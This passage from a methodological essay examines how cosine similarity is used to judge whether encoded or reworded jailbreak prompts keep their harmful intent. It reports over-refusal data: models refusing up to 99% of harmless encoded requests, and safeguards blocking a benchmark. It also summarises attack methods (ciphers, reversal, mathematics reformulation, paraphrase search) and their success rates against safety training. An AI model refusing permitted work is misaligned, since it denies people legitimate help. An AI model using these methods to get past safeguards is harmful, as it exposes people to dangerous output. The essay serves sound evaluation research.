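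The case for a link therefore depends on comparisons with other researchers' results. Reordering words, the encoding most similar to the original, had been the least successful of the reversal methods on GPT-4. The best of the 16 earlier methods that Husain lists, a text-reversal attack, had succeeded on 88% of the same 50 requests, three fewer requests than the numerical encodings, which succeeded on 94%. Three people judged the numerical encodings by majority vote, while a GPT model had judged the earlier methods. Husain cites an agreement rate of about 90% between the two approaches, so they could disagree on about five of the 50 requests.

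The wrapper varied too, because each encoding needed its own decoding instructions. One of the earlier methods listed, a common binary-to-text encoding, had a success rate of 0%, which seems to conflict with the hypothesis. Husain didn't measure its similarity to the originals, but it was probably low because the encoding leaves no readable words. GPT-4 may have been unable to decode it, in which case the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but only because the hypothesis includes a condition about decoding.

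Results from a single target model may also not hold for others. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a character-reversal attack on eight models. It succeeded on 88.0% to 95.5% of requests for five of them, 39.5% for a sixth, and none for two Llama 3 models. The similarity between the requests and their reversed versions was the same for all eight. Miao and colleagues suspect that the Llama models easily detect and refuse such text. The success rate would also be zero if the models couldn't decode it.

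### High similarity as proof that the intent survived

Miao and colleagues used cosine similarity to check whether their attack kept the original intent of a request. The attack spreads the request over several conversational turns in ordinary language. They embedded the original requests and the attack prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Their attack scored higher than three others, including one that hides requests in computer code, and they took this as evidence of better "semantic fidelity".

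Part of the advantage may come from the fact that they made up to three versions of each attack and reported the highest similarity, so versions scoring 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would count as 0.8. One rival attack had up to five attempts, but the code encoding had a single version. Their rewording also deliberately keeps important terms from the request, which would raise the cosine similarity even if the rest of the request changed.

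The result for the code encoding counts against their interpretation. It scored lower on similarity, but its average success rate across the eight models was 69.8%. The judge was given the original request, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the top score, which was for harmful answers that closely matched the request's intent. So most of the time, an encoding with supposedly poor fidelity still produced answers that fit the original request. Miao and colleagues do point out in an appendix that the embeddings and the judge measure different things.

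Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built the same interpretation into a formula for rating rewritten prompts, the Optimus score. It uses S, the cosine similarity to the original with negative values set to zero, and H, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewritten prompt is unsafe. They describe a higher S as stronger preservation of the malicious intent. The core of the score is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − H:

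> 2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)

Two further factors lower the score if S is so high that the prompt is nearly a copy, or if H is so low that the harmful intent may have disappeared. The best combination is near S = 0.57 and H = 0.43, where the core equals 0.57. If S were 0.27 and H stayed the same, the core would fall to 0.37. Encoders differ in their typical scores, so this is only a rough rating of the mathematics problems, but they would score lower, as if they had lost their intent, even though they drew harmful answers so often.

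Hossain and colleagues compared nine combinations of encoder and classifier and preferred the one with the highest average S over their prompts. A high average doesn't show that S measures intent; someone would have to check whether the prompts with high S kept their original intent.

### Similarity as a limit on how far a rewrite may stray

A more modest use is to set a minimum similarity and ignore everything below it. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, wanted to know whether models that refuse a harmful question also refuse naturally worded questions related to it. To define "related", they required a new question x′ to satisfy this condition, where x is the original and ε is the permitted distance:

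> 1 − cos(x, x′) < ε

With GPT-3.5 as the target, the success rate of the generated questions fell as the minimum cosine similarity rose, and was close to 80% at a minimum of 0.7. This is partly consistent with Husain's hypothesis. But a higher minimum also leaves fewer questions to try, which could explain some of the fall. And 80% is a high success rate for questions that are still fairly similar to the original.

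Addepalli and colleagues' results for simple paraphrases further weaken the argument that a prompt must change its meaning to get past safety training. None of their 100 original questions drew a harmful answer from GPT-4o on a single attempt, and only 3% did in 100 attempts. When they tried about 1,000 paraphrases of each question, at least one paraphrase succeeded for 67% of the questions. The larger number of attempts must have helped, but a paraphrase normally asks for the same thing as the original.

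Addepalli and colleagues warn that someone could write a prompt close to the original in embedding space but with a different meaning. They therefore generated their questions without using the encoder that sets the similarity limit. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* supports this precaution.

That 2026 study describes a search for altered questions that make a model give false answers. The search used a minimum cosine similarity as a guide because it was quick to compute, and a stricter test then checked whether the original and altered questions implied each other. With minimums between 0.75 and 0.95, the search nearly always found apparent successes, but the stricter test rejected most of them. The researchers settled on a minimum of 0.99.

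### Why the same score supports conflicting conclusions

The letter-shifted fern question asks exactly what the original asks, even if the two have a low cosine similarity. Bethany and colleagues would infer from a low similarity that the meaning had shifted. Husain would consider the encoded question a promising disguise, Miao and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues would conclude that it had lost much of its intent, and Addepalli and colleagues would exclude it as too distant.

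Each interpretation depends on an assumption about the encoder:

- Treating a low score as a change of meaning assumes that the encoder would have recognised the same request in its new form. The training data of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 give little reason to expect this.
- Treating a low score as a good disguise assumes that safeguards respond to roughly what the encoder measures. This could be true of a guard built on embeddings, but it needs separate evidence for a target model's own refusals.
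- Treating a high score as preserved intent assumes that a prompt asking for something else would score lower. Negated sentences and altered numbers are known exceptions.
- Using the score as a limit assumes only that very distant texts are usually about something else. For ordinary language this is close to what contrastive training rewards, though texts within the limit can still differ in meaning.

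The studies also differed in the kind of text they compared. Hossain et al. and Addepalli et al. used prompts in ordinary language, where the cosine should depend largely on subject and wording. Encoding a prompt as a cipher or a mathematics problem changes its form so much that form may account for most of the score.

Similarity scores from different encoders are not directly comparable. Strings of numbers scored 0.68 to 0.69 in text-embedding-ada-002, while mathematics problems containing English phrases from the request averaged 0.27 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If both encoders used the same scale, these scores would mean that a string of numbers is closer to a question than English phrases about the same subject are.

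### What t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve

Bethany and colleagues called their plot "strong visual evidence" of a change in meaning. A t-SNE plot has to squeeze 384 dimensions into two, and it does so by trying to keep neighbours together. For each text i, the method gives every other text j a share that shrinks with the distance d between their embeddings:

> p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

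The sum covers all texts except i. The method sets the width σᵢ so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then computes similar shares from positions in the plane and moves the points to make the two sets of shares match as closely as it can.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how much this discards. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged, just as adding the same amount to every cosine does in the contrastive loss. So does multiplying every distance by a constant, because σᵢ adjusts to compensate.

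For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. If texts of the same format have a cosine of 0.8 and texts of different formats have a cosine of 0.2, the squared distances are 0.4 and 1.6. Dividing both by 6 and adding 4/3 gives 1.4 and 1.6, the squared distances in a second collection where the cosines are 0.3 and 0.2. t-SNE can produce exactly the same two clusters from both collections, even though the formats are far apart in the first and barely distinguishable in the second.

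Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. They also made a weakly separated imitation of a real genetics dataset with 2,638 points. The imitation kept each point's neighbours in the same order of distance, and its plot was very hard to tell from the original's. Earlier proofs show that round, clearly separated clusters in the data do appear as clusters in the plot. The plot of the mathematics problems is therefore reasonable evidence that their nearest neighbours were mostly other mathematics problems, but the width of the gap isn't evidence of how far anything shifted.

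Husain used UMAP, a related method that links each point to a chosen number of neighbours and lays out the resulting network in two dimensions. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, reports a test on points scattered at random through a cube. When the number of neighbours was low, the plot showed structure that came only from random noise. The layout also changes from one run to the next. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to confirm by experiment any apparent finding from such a plot.

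### Clusters that follow format

Husain's plot has three groups: the original prompts and the versions with reordered words, the versions with reversed letters, and the numerical versions. Every encoding used the same 520 requests and a rule that kept them recoverable, except perhaps for details such as capital letters. If the embeddings had grouped the prompts by meaning, each request would have been next to its own encoded versions. Instead, the groups correspond to ordinary words, reversed words and numbers. Husain labels the plot as GPT-4's embedding space, but the embeddings came from text-embedding-ada-002, a separate model.

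Undisguised texts can separate in the same way. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases with a multilingual encoder. The direction in which the embeddings varied most divided the two languages almost perfectly. In one multilingual search, the top result was the matching document 18% of the time, which rose to 83% after they removed the part of the embeddings that predicted language. The original embeddings therefore contained the information needed to match the documents, but the distances between them mostly reflected language.

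all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was one of the ten encoders they tested, and it had a similar problem with English texts from different sources. Fan and colleagues sorted summaries of US bills and newspaper articles into 21 clusters, one for each topic in the data. At first, 35% of the texts belonged to the main topic of their cluster, and removing information about the source raised this to 51%. They suggest that training contributes to the problem: batches often come from a single source, so an encoder gets little practice at placing texts from different sources together.

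In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to cluster Swiss legal texts in three languages without using language labels. Removing the differences between those clusters worked as well as removing the differences between the labelled languages, which indicates that the clusters largely matched the languages. The match was poorer for US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, so format doesn't always determine the main clusters.

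The mathematics problems differed from the original questions in vocabulary, symbols, length and layout, and probably in much the same way each time. These differences could produce two clusters whether or not the requests had changed. Plain and wrapped questions would probably form two clusters too. In the wrapper calculation, a wrapped question still contained its original word for word, but it was much closer to another wrapped question than to that original.

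## Baselines and controls needed to interpret a similarity score

To interpret a cosine similarity of 0.27 or 0.68, a reader needs to know what score the same encoder gives to unrelated texts. This baseline similarity differs greatly between encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it for 19 encoders, using random pairs of texts from seven standard datasets. For three encoders built to compare texts, the average was 0.018 (all-MiniLM-L6), 0.316 (BGE-base) and 0.696 (E5-large). It was 0.996 for GPT-2, a language model not trained for that purpose.

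### Why unrelated texts can have a high cosine

If an encoder's embeddings pointed equally in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines close to 0. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives a typical size of about 0.051 for embeddings with 384 entries. The squares of the entries in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/384 and a single entry has a typical size of 1/√384. The cosine between two random directions has the same typical size.

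Most encoders spread their embeddings less evenly. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and one form of it is a component that all the embeddings share. Suppose that every embedding consists of a shared part of length √0.7 and an individual part of length √0.3 at right angles to it, which gives a total length of 1. If the individual parts of two texts have a cosine of c, the full embeddings have:

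> cos = 0.7 + 0.3c

Unrelated texts with c = 0 score 0.7, and paraphrases with c = 0.8 score 0.94. The scores now fall in a narrow range, but a higher c still gives a higher score.

*IsoScore* (2021), a paper on measuring how evenly embeddings fill their space, shows that subtracting the average embedding from every vector can bring the mean cosine of random pairs from nearly 1 down to 0 without changing how the points are arranged. A high baseline therefore doesn't prove that an encoder is bad at telling texts apart. Parupudi counts E5-large among the encoders whose variation is well spread across dimensions, despite its baseline of 0.696. For the ten encoders in that group, replacing cosine with the best of the other measures improved the ranking of text pairs by only 0.001 on average, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-2 has a more serious problem, since a single dimension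 accounts for 41% of the variation in its vectors, and other measures did rank its text pairs better than cosine.

Training settings also affect the band. The contrastive loss has a constant s, which was 5 in the earlier example. E5's developers used a temperature of 0.01, equivalent to s = 100. If the true partner has a cosine of 0.80 and two other candidates have 0.75 and 0.73, the true partner's share is 0.40 with s = 5 and 0.99 with s = 100. With s = 100, small differences in cosine are enough to make the loss low, so training does little to spread the scores out.

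In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page of an E5 model, a user reports a score of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and a random string of letters. Every text had the same short prefix, which may have raised the scores a little. A reply, apparently from a developer, attributes the 0.7 to 1.0 range of scores to the low temperature and adds that only their order matters for search. With this encoder, a ciphertext that scores 0.8 against its original could be no closer to it than gibberish.

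### Baselines of the encoders used on encoded prompts

Parupudi's figure of 0.018 is reliable, at least for short English texts, for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that Bethany and colleagues used. Parupudi also estimates that the encoder effectively uses about 37% of its 384 dimensions, or 142. This suggests cosines between unrelated texts typically differ from their average by around 1/√142, or 0.08. The mean of 0.2705 for the mathematics problems is well above the level for unrelated sentences.

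The evidence is weaker for text-embedding-ada-002, the encoder in Husain's comparison. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) compared six models in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, using all pairs from about 80,000 English words. Random pairs had a higher expected cosine similarity in ada-002 than in a smaller, 384-dimensional sentence encoder, but the paper shows the distributions only as a plot.

Two informal sources give numbers for both encoders on the same texts. One is a notebook, *OpenAI vs SBERT embeddings on similar vs dissimilar texts*, which compares 1,000-character passages. The other is a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002’s embedding*.

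| Pair of texts | ada-002 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages from the same web page (notebook) | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| A web page and a legal text (notebook) | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Two unrelated short sentences (forum) | 0.75 | 0.03 |

In the notebook, average ada-002 similarities between passages from different sources never fell below 0.66. In another forum thread, *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user got a similarity of 0.70 between a sentence about recession and one about tulips. These samples are small and unsystematic, but they agree fairly well, so a baseline of around 0.7 seems likely.

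If so, the strings of numbers in Husain's study, at 0.68 to 0.69, scored about as low as unrelated English texts do. The mathematics problems had a much lower raw score than the strings but were further above their encoder's baseline.

The baseline for a similarity score depends on the kind of text as well as the encoder. Forum users found that ada-002 gave "dog" and "asteroid" a cosine of 0.82, but gave a long nonsense string and the letter "z" 0.68. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) reports a test in which model answers and random words had a cosine of about 0 with a Sentence Transformers encoder and about 0.5 with the Universal Sentence Encoder. A baseline from ordinary sentences may be wrong for a short question and a long mathematics problem, so researchers need to measure it on the texts they are studying.

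### Calibrating cosines against human ratings

A baseline fixes only the bottom of the scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared scores along the whole scale from six encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark. All six ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86.

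The same cosine corresponded to different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had mean human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 for three of the encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but 0.63 for BGE-base and 0.19 to 0.21 for E5-base and GTE-base. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more, while a minimum cosine of 0.8 accepted from 17.5% to 84.5% of pairs, depending on the encoder.

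Tacheny's remedy leaves the embeddings alone and converts each encoder's cosine s into an estimated human rating g(s). The simplest of the three conversions tested is an S-shaped curve:

> g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here a controls how steeply the rating rises, and b moves the curve left or right. Tacheny fitted a and b for each encoder by minimizing squared error on 5,749 other rated pairs. To use invented values, a cosine of 0.8 would become a rating of 0.77 for an encoder with a = 6 and b = −3.6, but 0.20 for one with a = 20 and b = −17.4.

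The conversion is monotone, so it can't reverse the order of two pairs. On the test pairs, it reduced the average gap between scores and human ratings from up to 0.359 to 0.039 or less for every encoder. Two more-flexible curves worked about equally well. A threshold of 0.8 also became more consistent. After conversion, 79% to 86% of the pairs above it had human ratings of at least 0.8, compared with 29% to 73% for raw cosines.

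These conversions did not carry over to two other datasets, in which people had rated how related sentences were. The converted scores were too low for all six encoders. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, they were less accurate than the raw cosines, with the average gap rising from 0.05 to 0.09 on one dataset and from 0.05 to 0.14 on the other. Tacheny thinks the different rating instructions are the most plausible cause, but the sentences also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

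Encoded prompts are much further from the STS Benchmark than either of those datasets is. It isn't clear what human rating a calibration should aim for, because someone who doesn't know the cipher would probably rate the fern question and its letter-shifted copy at 0, while someone who does might rate them at 1. Most of the benchmark's texts are also single sentences, whereas a mathematics problem can fill a page.

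A more basic problem is that no monotone conversion can correct a wrong ranking. If an encoder scores a negated sentence at 0.98 and a reversible ciphertext at 0.1, every such conversion will leave the ciphertext at or below the negated sentence. Calibration can correct the scale for encoders that already rank pairs well, but nobody has shown that encoders do this for ciphertext.

### When cosines are mathematically arbitrary

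Some models leave the cosine similarities between their embeddings undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a type of linear model common in recommendation systems. The model gives each user and each item, such as a film, an embedding and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two.

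Suppose a user is at (2, 3) and two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the films, which are the model's predictions, are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second entry by 10 and dividing each film's second entry by 10 moves the user to (2, 30) and the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, so both versions fit the data equally well, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98.

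Whether this freedom exists depends on regularisation, the penalty that training applies to large values. One common method penalises only the product of the two sets of embeddings, which makes any such rescaling equally good. In one special case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

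The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but they didn't test any. They suggest training directly on cosine similarity as one remedy, and the developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did this. Stretching one entry of that model's embeddings would change the cosines in its training loss, so the film example doesn't apply to it in this simple form. The proof is a good reason to check what an encoder's training determines, but it doesn't make the 0.2705 arbitrary.

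### Rescaling a score between two anchors

A simple way to put scores from different encoders on a comparable scale is to measure two reference points with each encoder. One is the average cosine of unrelated texts, and the other is the average cosine of faithful paraphrases. For an encoded prompt with cosine s, the rescaled score is:

> (s − unrelated) / (paraphrase − unrelated)

A result of 0 means that the encoded prompt is as far from its original as an unrelated text is, and 1 means that it is as close as a paraphrase. All the values in this example are invented:

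| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded prompts and their originals | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated texts | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Faithful paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Rescaled score | 0.22 / 0.75 = 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.25 = −0.04 |

Encoder B has a far higher raw score than encoder A, but its encoded prompts are no closer to the originals than unrelated texts are. Encoder A's score is more than a quarter of the way from the score for unrelated texts to the score for paraphrases.

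The rescaled score is sensitive to errors in the anchors, especially when the band between them is narrow. Lowering the unrelated score by 0.05 would raise encoder A's result from 0.29 to 0.34, but encoder B's from −0.04 to 0.13. The rough baselines available for ada-002 vary by more than 0.05, so we can't tell from them whether Husain's number strings would score slightly above or below 0.

The score of 0.29 also isn't the share of the meaning that survived. The formula assumes that equal changes in cosine similarity reflect equal changes in meaning, and Tacheny's curves suggest that they don't. The formula also inherits every weakness of the encoder, so a negated request could score above 1 and a letter-shifted one below 0.

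### Control conditions

The anchors are only useful if the reference texts resemble the encoded prompts in everything except the feature under study. Four comparisons would cover the main alternative explanations for a low score:

| Texts to compare | What the result helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| An original prompt and the encoded version of a different request | The baseline for this format and subject |
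| An original prompt and a faithful paraphrase in plain language | The score for the same request in new words |
| A harmless request and its own encoded version | Whether the drop depends on harmful content |
| An original prompt and the same prompt, unencoded, inside the wrapper | How much the added text lowers the score |

Mismatched pairs, which match each original prompt with the encoded version of a different one, take almost no extra computation because the embeddings already exist. With 120 originals and 120 encoded prompts, there are 120 × 119 = 14,280 such pairs. Their average similarity is a better lower reference point than a figure from ordinary sentences, because it reflects the same differences in length and layout as the matched pairs.

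Human reviewers should check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing as the original prompt, since using an encoder to select paraphrases would be circular. It would also help to include paraphrases that match the encoded prompts in length, because a ten-word paraphrase of a ten-word question has an advantage that comes from its similar length rather than its meaning.

The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in subject and length. JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the harmful ones averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. If one of each is picked at random, the longer is the harmful one about 65% of the time. If harmless requests lose as much similarity as harmful ones do, the loss comes from the encoding in general and is not evidence that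 the encoding hides harm in particular.

The wrapper control measures how much the text around a request dilutes the similarity score. It is easy to run for a cipher, where the wrapper and the encoded request are separate. A language model's reformulation mixes the request with stock mathematical wording, so the control has no exact equivalent there. Placing the plain request inside an unrelated mathematics problem of similar length would be a reasonable approximation.

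Suppose an experiment with one encoder gave these averages, again invented: 0.45 for the plain request in its wrapper, 0.27 for the encoded request in the same wrapper, and 0.20 for mismatched pairs. The original has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the wrapper lowered the score by 0.55 and the encoding lowered it by a further 0.18. The encoded prompts would still be 0.07 closer to their own originals than to other requests. If a paper reported only the 0.27, readers could not calculate any of these differences.

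### Crossing harmful and harmless requests with each form

Zhang, Xu and colleagues used similar controls to study refusals. Their study shows how misleading a result can be without these controls. It did not measure embeddings, so it can't show how much of a low cosine similarity is due to a wrapper.

The researchers gave four small open models the JailbreakBench requests in three forms: plain, in the wrapper but unencoded, and in the wrapper with some letters replaced by look-alike characters. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

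| Model | Plain | Wrapper only | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

The four models refused 88% to 98% of harmful encoded requests, but their refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 33% to 99%. Llama no longer refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, while Qwen's refusal rate was still 55 percentage points higher for harmful requests. Testing only harmful requests would have made all four models look about equally safe.

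The wrapper-only form separates the wrapper's effect from the effect of changing the characters. For Llama, the wrapper alone reduced the gap between harmful and harmless refusals from 83 points to 16, a loss of 67 points (95% confidence interval 56 to 78). For Qwen, the wrapper reduced the gap by about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and changing the characters reduced it by 25. For Mistral, the wrapper widened the gap by 12 points and changing the characters then narrowed it by 21. The wrapper's effect on one model was evidently a poor guide to its effect on another, and the same may be true of encoders.

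Results from one encoding also may not hold for another. Llama's gap was 0 points with look-alike characters but 18 points with a bold mathematical alphabet.

These controls seem to be rare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a prompt and found only one that reported how often harmless requests in the same form were refused or flagged. In that study, by Handa and colleagues, the rate reached 40% for one model and cipher. *Jailbroken* included a harmless control, but it used a single prompt and scored whether the model answered correctly.

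### Matching each encoded prompt to its original

A matching test can show whether the embeddings identify individual requests, which an average cosine can't do even with good anchors. For each of the 120 encoded prompts, a researcher computes the cosine with all 120 originals and checks whether the prompt's own original scores highest. Random guessing would produce about one correct match in total, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

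This test avoids many of the problems with baselines. Adding 0.7 to every cosine would not change the matches, nor would applying any strictly increasing calibration curve. The test can also succeed when the average similarity is low. In the wrapper calculation, the wrapped fern question would be correctly matched to the plain fern question despite their cosine of 0.27, because its cosine with the plain train question was 0.

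A high success rate would show that the embeddings keep something specific to each request. Bethany and colleagues' mathematics problems would probably be matched to their original requests much more often than chance, because the printed examples name the main action in plain English. That would be evidence against the idea that encoding removed the meaning, but it wouldn't prove that each problem asks for the same thing as its original. If only one of the 120 requests mentions ferns, the word "fern" is enough to identify it.

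Success would be more informative if the candidates included harder alternatives, such as "How often should I water a cactus?" and "How much water does a fern need?", beside the true original. An encoder that still picked the right question would have kept more than the subject. Given how encoders handle negation and numbers, many might fail this harder test even on plain paraphrases, so the same test should be run on those.

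Failure is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this encoder's distances don't connect the two forms. The request may still be fully recoverable. In the earlier example, where the embeddings of three questions were rotated by 90 degrees, all three encoded prompts are closest to the original train question. One match out of three is correct, which is the rate expected by chance, even though the rotation removed no information. A letter-shift cipher would probably fail for a similar reason.

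In that example, one original was the closest match for every encoded prompt. The same could happen with real embeddings if, say, one of the 120 originals mentioned an equation. Researchers should report how often each original was chosen and the average rank of the correct one, which would be 60.5 under random ordering. They could also repeat the test after subtracting each format's average embedding from the embeddings of texts in that format. If matching improves sharply, a shared difference in format was hiding information about the requests, as Fan and colleagues found with languages.

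### Uncertainty and repetition across encoders

With 120 prompts, random variation can noticeably shift the success rate. If 30 prompts matched, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 33%. If none matched, the interval would extend up to 3% and include the chance rate of 0.8%.

A common method for average cosines is the bootstrap, which draws 120 requests at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, recomputes the average, and does this thousands of times to measure how much the average varies. The draw should select whole requests because each request appears in 238 of the 14,280 mismatched pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the interval far too narrow. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) handles a similar problem this way. It compares many generated hypotheses for each scientific paper,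 averages the cosines within each paper, and bases its intervals on the papers. For a rescaled score, both anchors should also be recomputed in each draw, since they are uncertain too.

Reformulations of the same request also vary, so scoring several for each request would show how much of the result depends on a lucky or unlucky rewrite. They should count as repeats of one request, not as new requests.

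The whole procedure then needs repeating with other encoders. Tacheny found that any two of the six encoders disagreed on 8% to 15% of comparisons when ordering pairs of sentences, even in ordinary English. Disagreement could well be greater for ciphers. Agreement would be more convincing if the encoders had different tokenisers, length limits and training data, since similar encoders can make the same mistake. Freestone and Karmaker Santu found that, of their six models, ada-002 and the small sentence encoder agreed most closely on which words were similar, despite their very different baselines.

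## Testing directly whether the request survives and is still harmful

Researchers can test without embeddings whether an encoded prompt still carries its request. They can ask a model to restate the request, have a judge compare the original and encoded prompts, or check whether the target model's answer provides what the original asked for. These tests also produce errors, mostly because models refuse, guess or misjudge.

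### Asking a model to restate the request

In a recovery test, the researcher gives a model the encoded prompt, asks it to write out the original request without answering it, and compares the result with the original. For a rule-based encoding there is only one correct result, so the comparison can be exact.

The encoded prompts themselves need checking first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues decoded all 120 of their stored prompts in a binary-to-text encoding and recovered every original exactly. They also found that the model they had used to translate requests into a classical language had refused a substantial minority of them. In those cases, the stored prompt was a refusal message, from which no target model could recover the request.

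*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested five models on nine kinds of encryption, using 78 harmless texts of varied length, style and subject. The models received an example of each kind but not the key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the texts exactly from a letter-shift cipher, and GPT-4o recovered 90%. With a reversed alphabet, Claude recovered 90% but GPT-4o only 17%. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro never exceeded 14% on the four easiest kinds.

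One of those four writes each letter as five symbols, using only two distinct symbols. A person can easily decode it with a table, yet no model recovered more than 1% of the texts. Maskey and colleagues suggest that this code is rare in training data, and note that it makes a text almost eight times as long in tokens. Whether a model could recover a text therefore depended on the combination of model and cipher, and how simple the cipher looks to a person predicted this poorly.

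Requiring an exact match is strict, because a single wrong letter counts as a failure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also accept a restatement that has a character similarity of at least 0.75 with the original and contains at least 60% of its content words. Suppose a model decodes the fern question as "How often should I water a cactus?" Changing one sentence into the other takes six single-letter edits, and the longer one has 34 characters, so a common measure of character similarity gives 1 − 6/34 = 0.82. If the content words are "water" and "fern", only half of them match, and the restatement fails. The second condition is needed because stock phrasing can raise character similarity to 0.9 even when the harmful part is missing. A restatement that drops a "not" could still meet both conditions.

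Refusals are a bigger problem. When Maskey and colleagues repeated the test with 100 harmful instructions, Claude's exact recovery fell from 99% to 64% for the letter shift and from 90% to 58% for the reversed alphabet. They attribute such falls to safety training. The letter-shift results support this. Their average overlap in words and phrases was 0.65, almost the same as the exact rate, so Claude seems to have either decoded an instruction perfectly or produced nothing like it, as it would if it refused. For the reversed alphabet, the overlap was 0.89, so most of the inexact results must have been close to the original, and they look more like spelling mistakes than refusals.

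It is therefore safer to measure recovery on harmless texts that match the harmful ones in length and vocabulary, though even that may not work with some newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every encoded problem in one subset of *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step reasoning, and *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the evaluation. *CryptanalysisBench* also reports that five models broke 65% to 86% of its main set of cryptanalysis tasks, so the 2025 recovery rates are probably well out of date.

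A successful restatement shows that the model can recover the request when asked to. The model may not recover it when the prompt asks for an answer instead. A model that restates a word problem as "How often should I water a fern?" may simply have guessed the most likely question about ferns. Reformulations also have no single correct restatement, so someone has to judge whether the restatement is equivalent to the original request.

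### Judging whether the two prompts have the same intent

A judge can also compare the encoded prompt directly with the original and say, usually with a yes or no, whether the meaning is the same. This is mainly useful for reformulations. With a rule-based encoding, the rule already determines whether the meaning is preserved, and a judge that can't read the cipher would wrongly answer no.

*HARMTRANSFORM* (Zhu, 2025) used this test on a system that rewrites harmful requests in less obvious language to produce data for safety training. DeepSeek-V3 judged that 73 of 100 rewrites kept the harmful intent. Some of the others had become ordinary harmless questions. A simpler method, in which one model wrote a single version, scored 77%. When that model reflected on its version and revised it, the score fell to 37%.

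A model will normally answer a harmless question, so counting every unrefused rewrite as a success overstates how well an attack works when some rewrites have lost the harmful intent. Zhu avoided this by counting a rewrite as effective only if it kept the intent and the target model didn't refuse it. The main system scored 36% and the revising model 18%. Dividing each score by the share of rewrites that kept the intent gives 49% for both, so the revising model scored lower because it lost the intent more often. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that the rewritten prompt keep the harmful intent and that the answer fulfil it.

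These figures depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the rewrites and may recognise its own way of disguising a request more easily than another reader would. Zhu reports no comparison with human judgments. With 100 rewrites, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is about 64% to 81%, counting only sampling error.

The result also depends on the judge's instructions. *LatentBreak* (2025) tells its intent judge to answer yes if someone could reasonably argue that the two prompts would lead to similar outcomes, and no only if the goals or topics clearly differ, apart from special rules for added negations and odd repetitions. The soil-moisture problem would probably count as keeping the intent of the fern question under that rule. A graded scale can record doubt about whether the intent is fully kept. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a scale from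 0 to 100, where 75 means the main goal is the same but a minor constraint or detail has changed, and 50 means a significant secondary goal has appeared or disappeared. The soil-moisture problem might score 75, because it adds an assumption about how soil dries.

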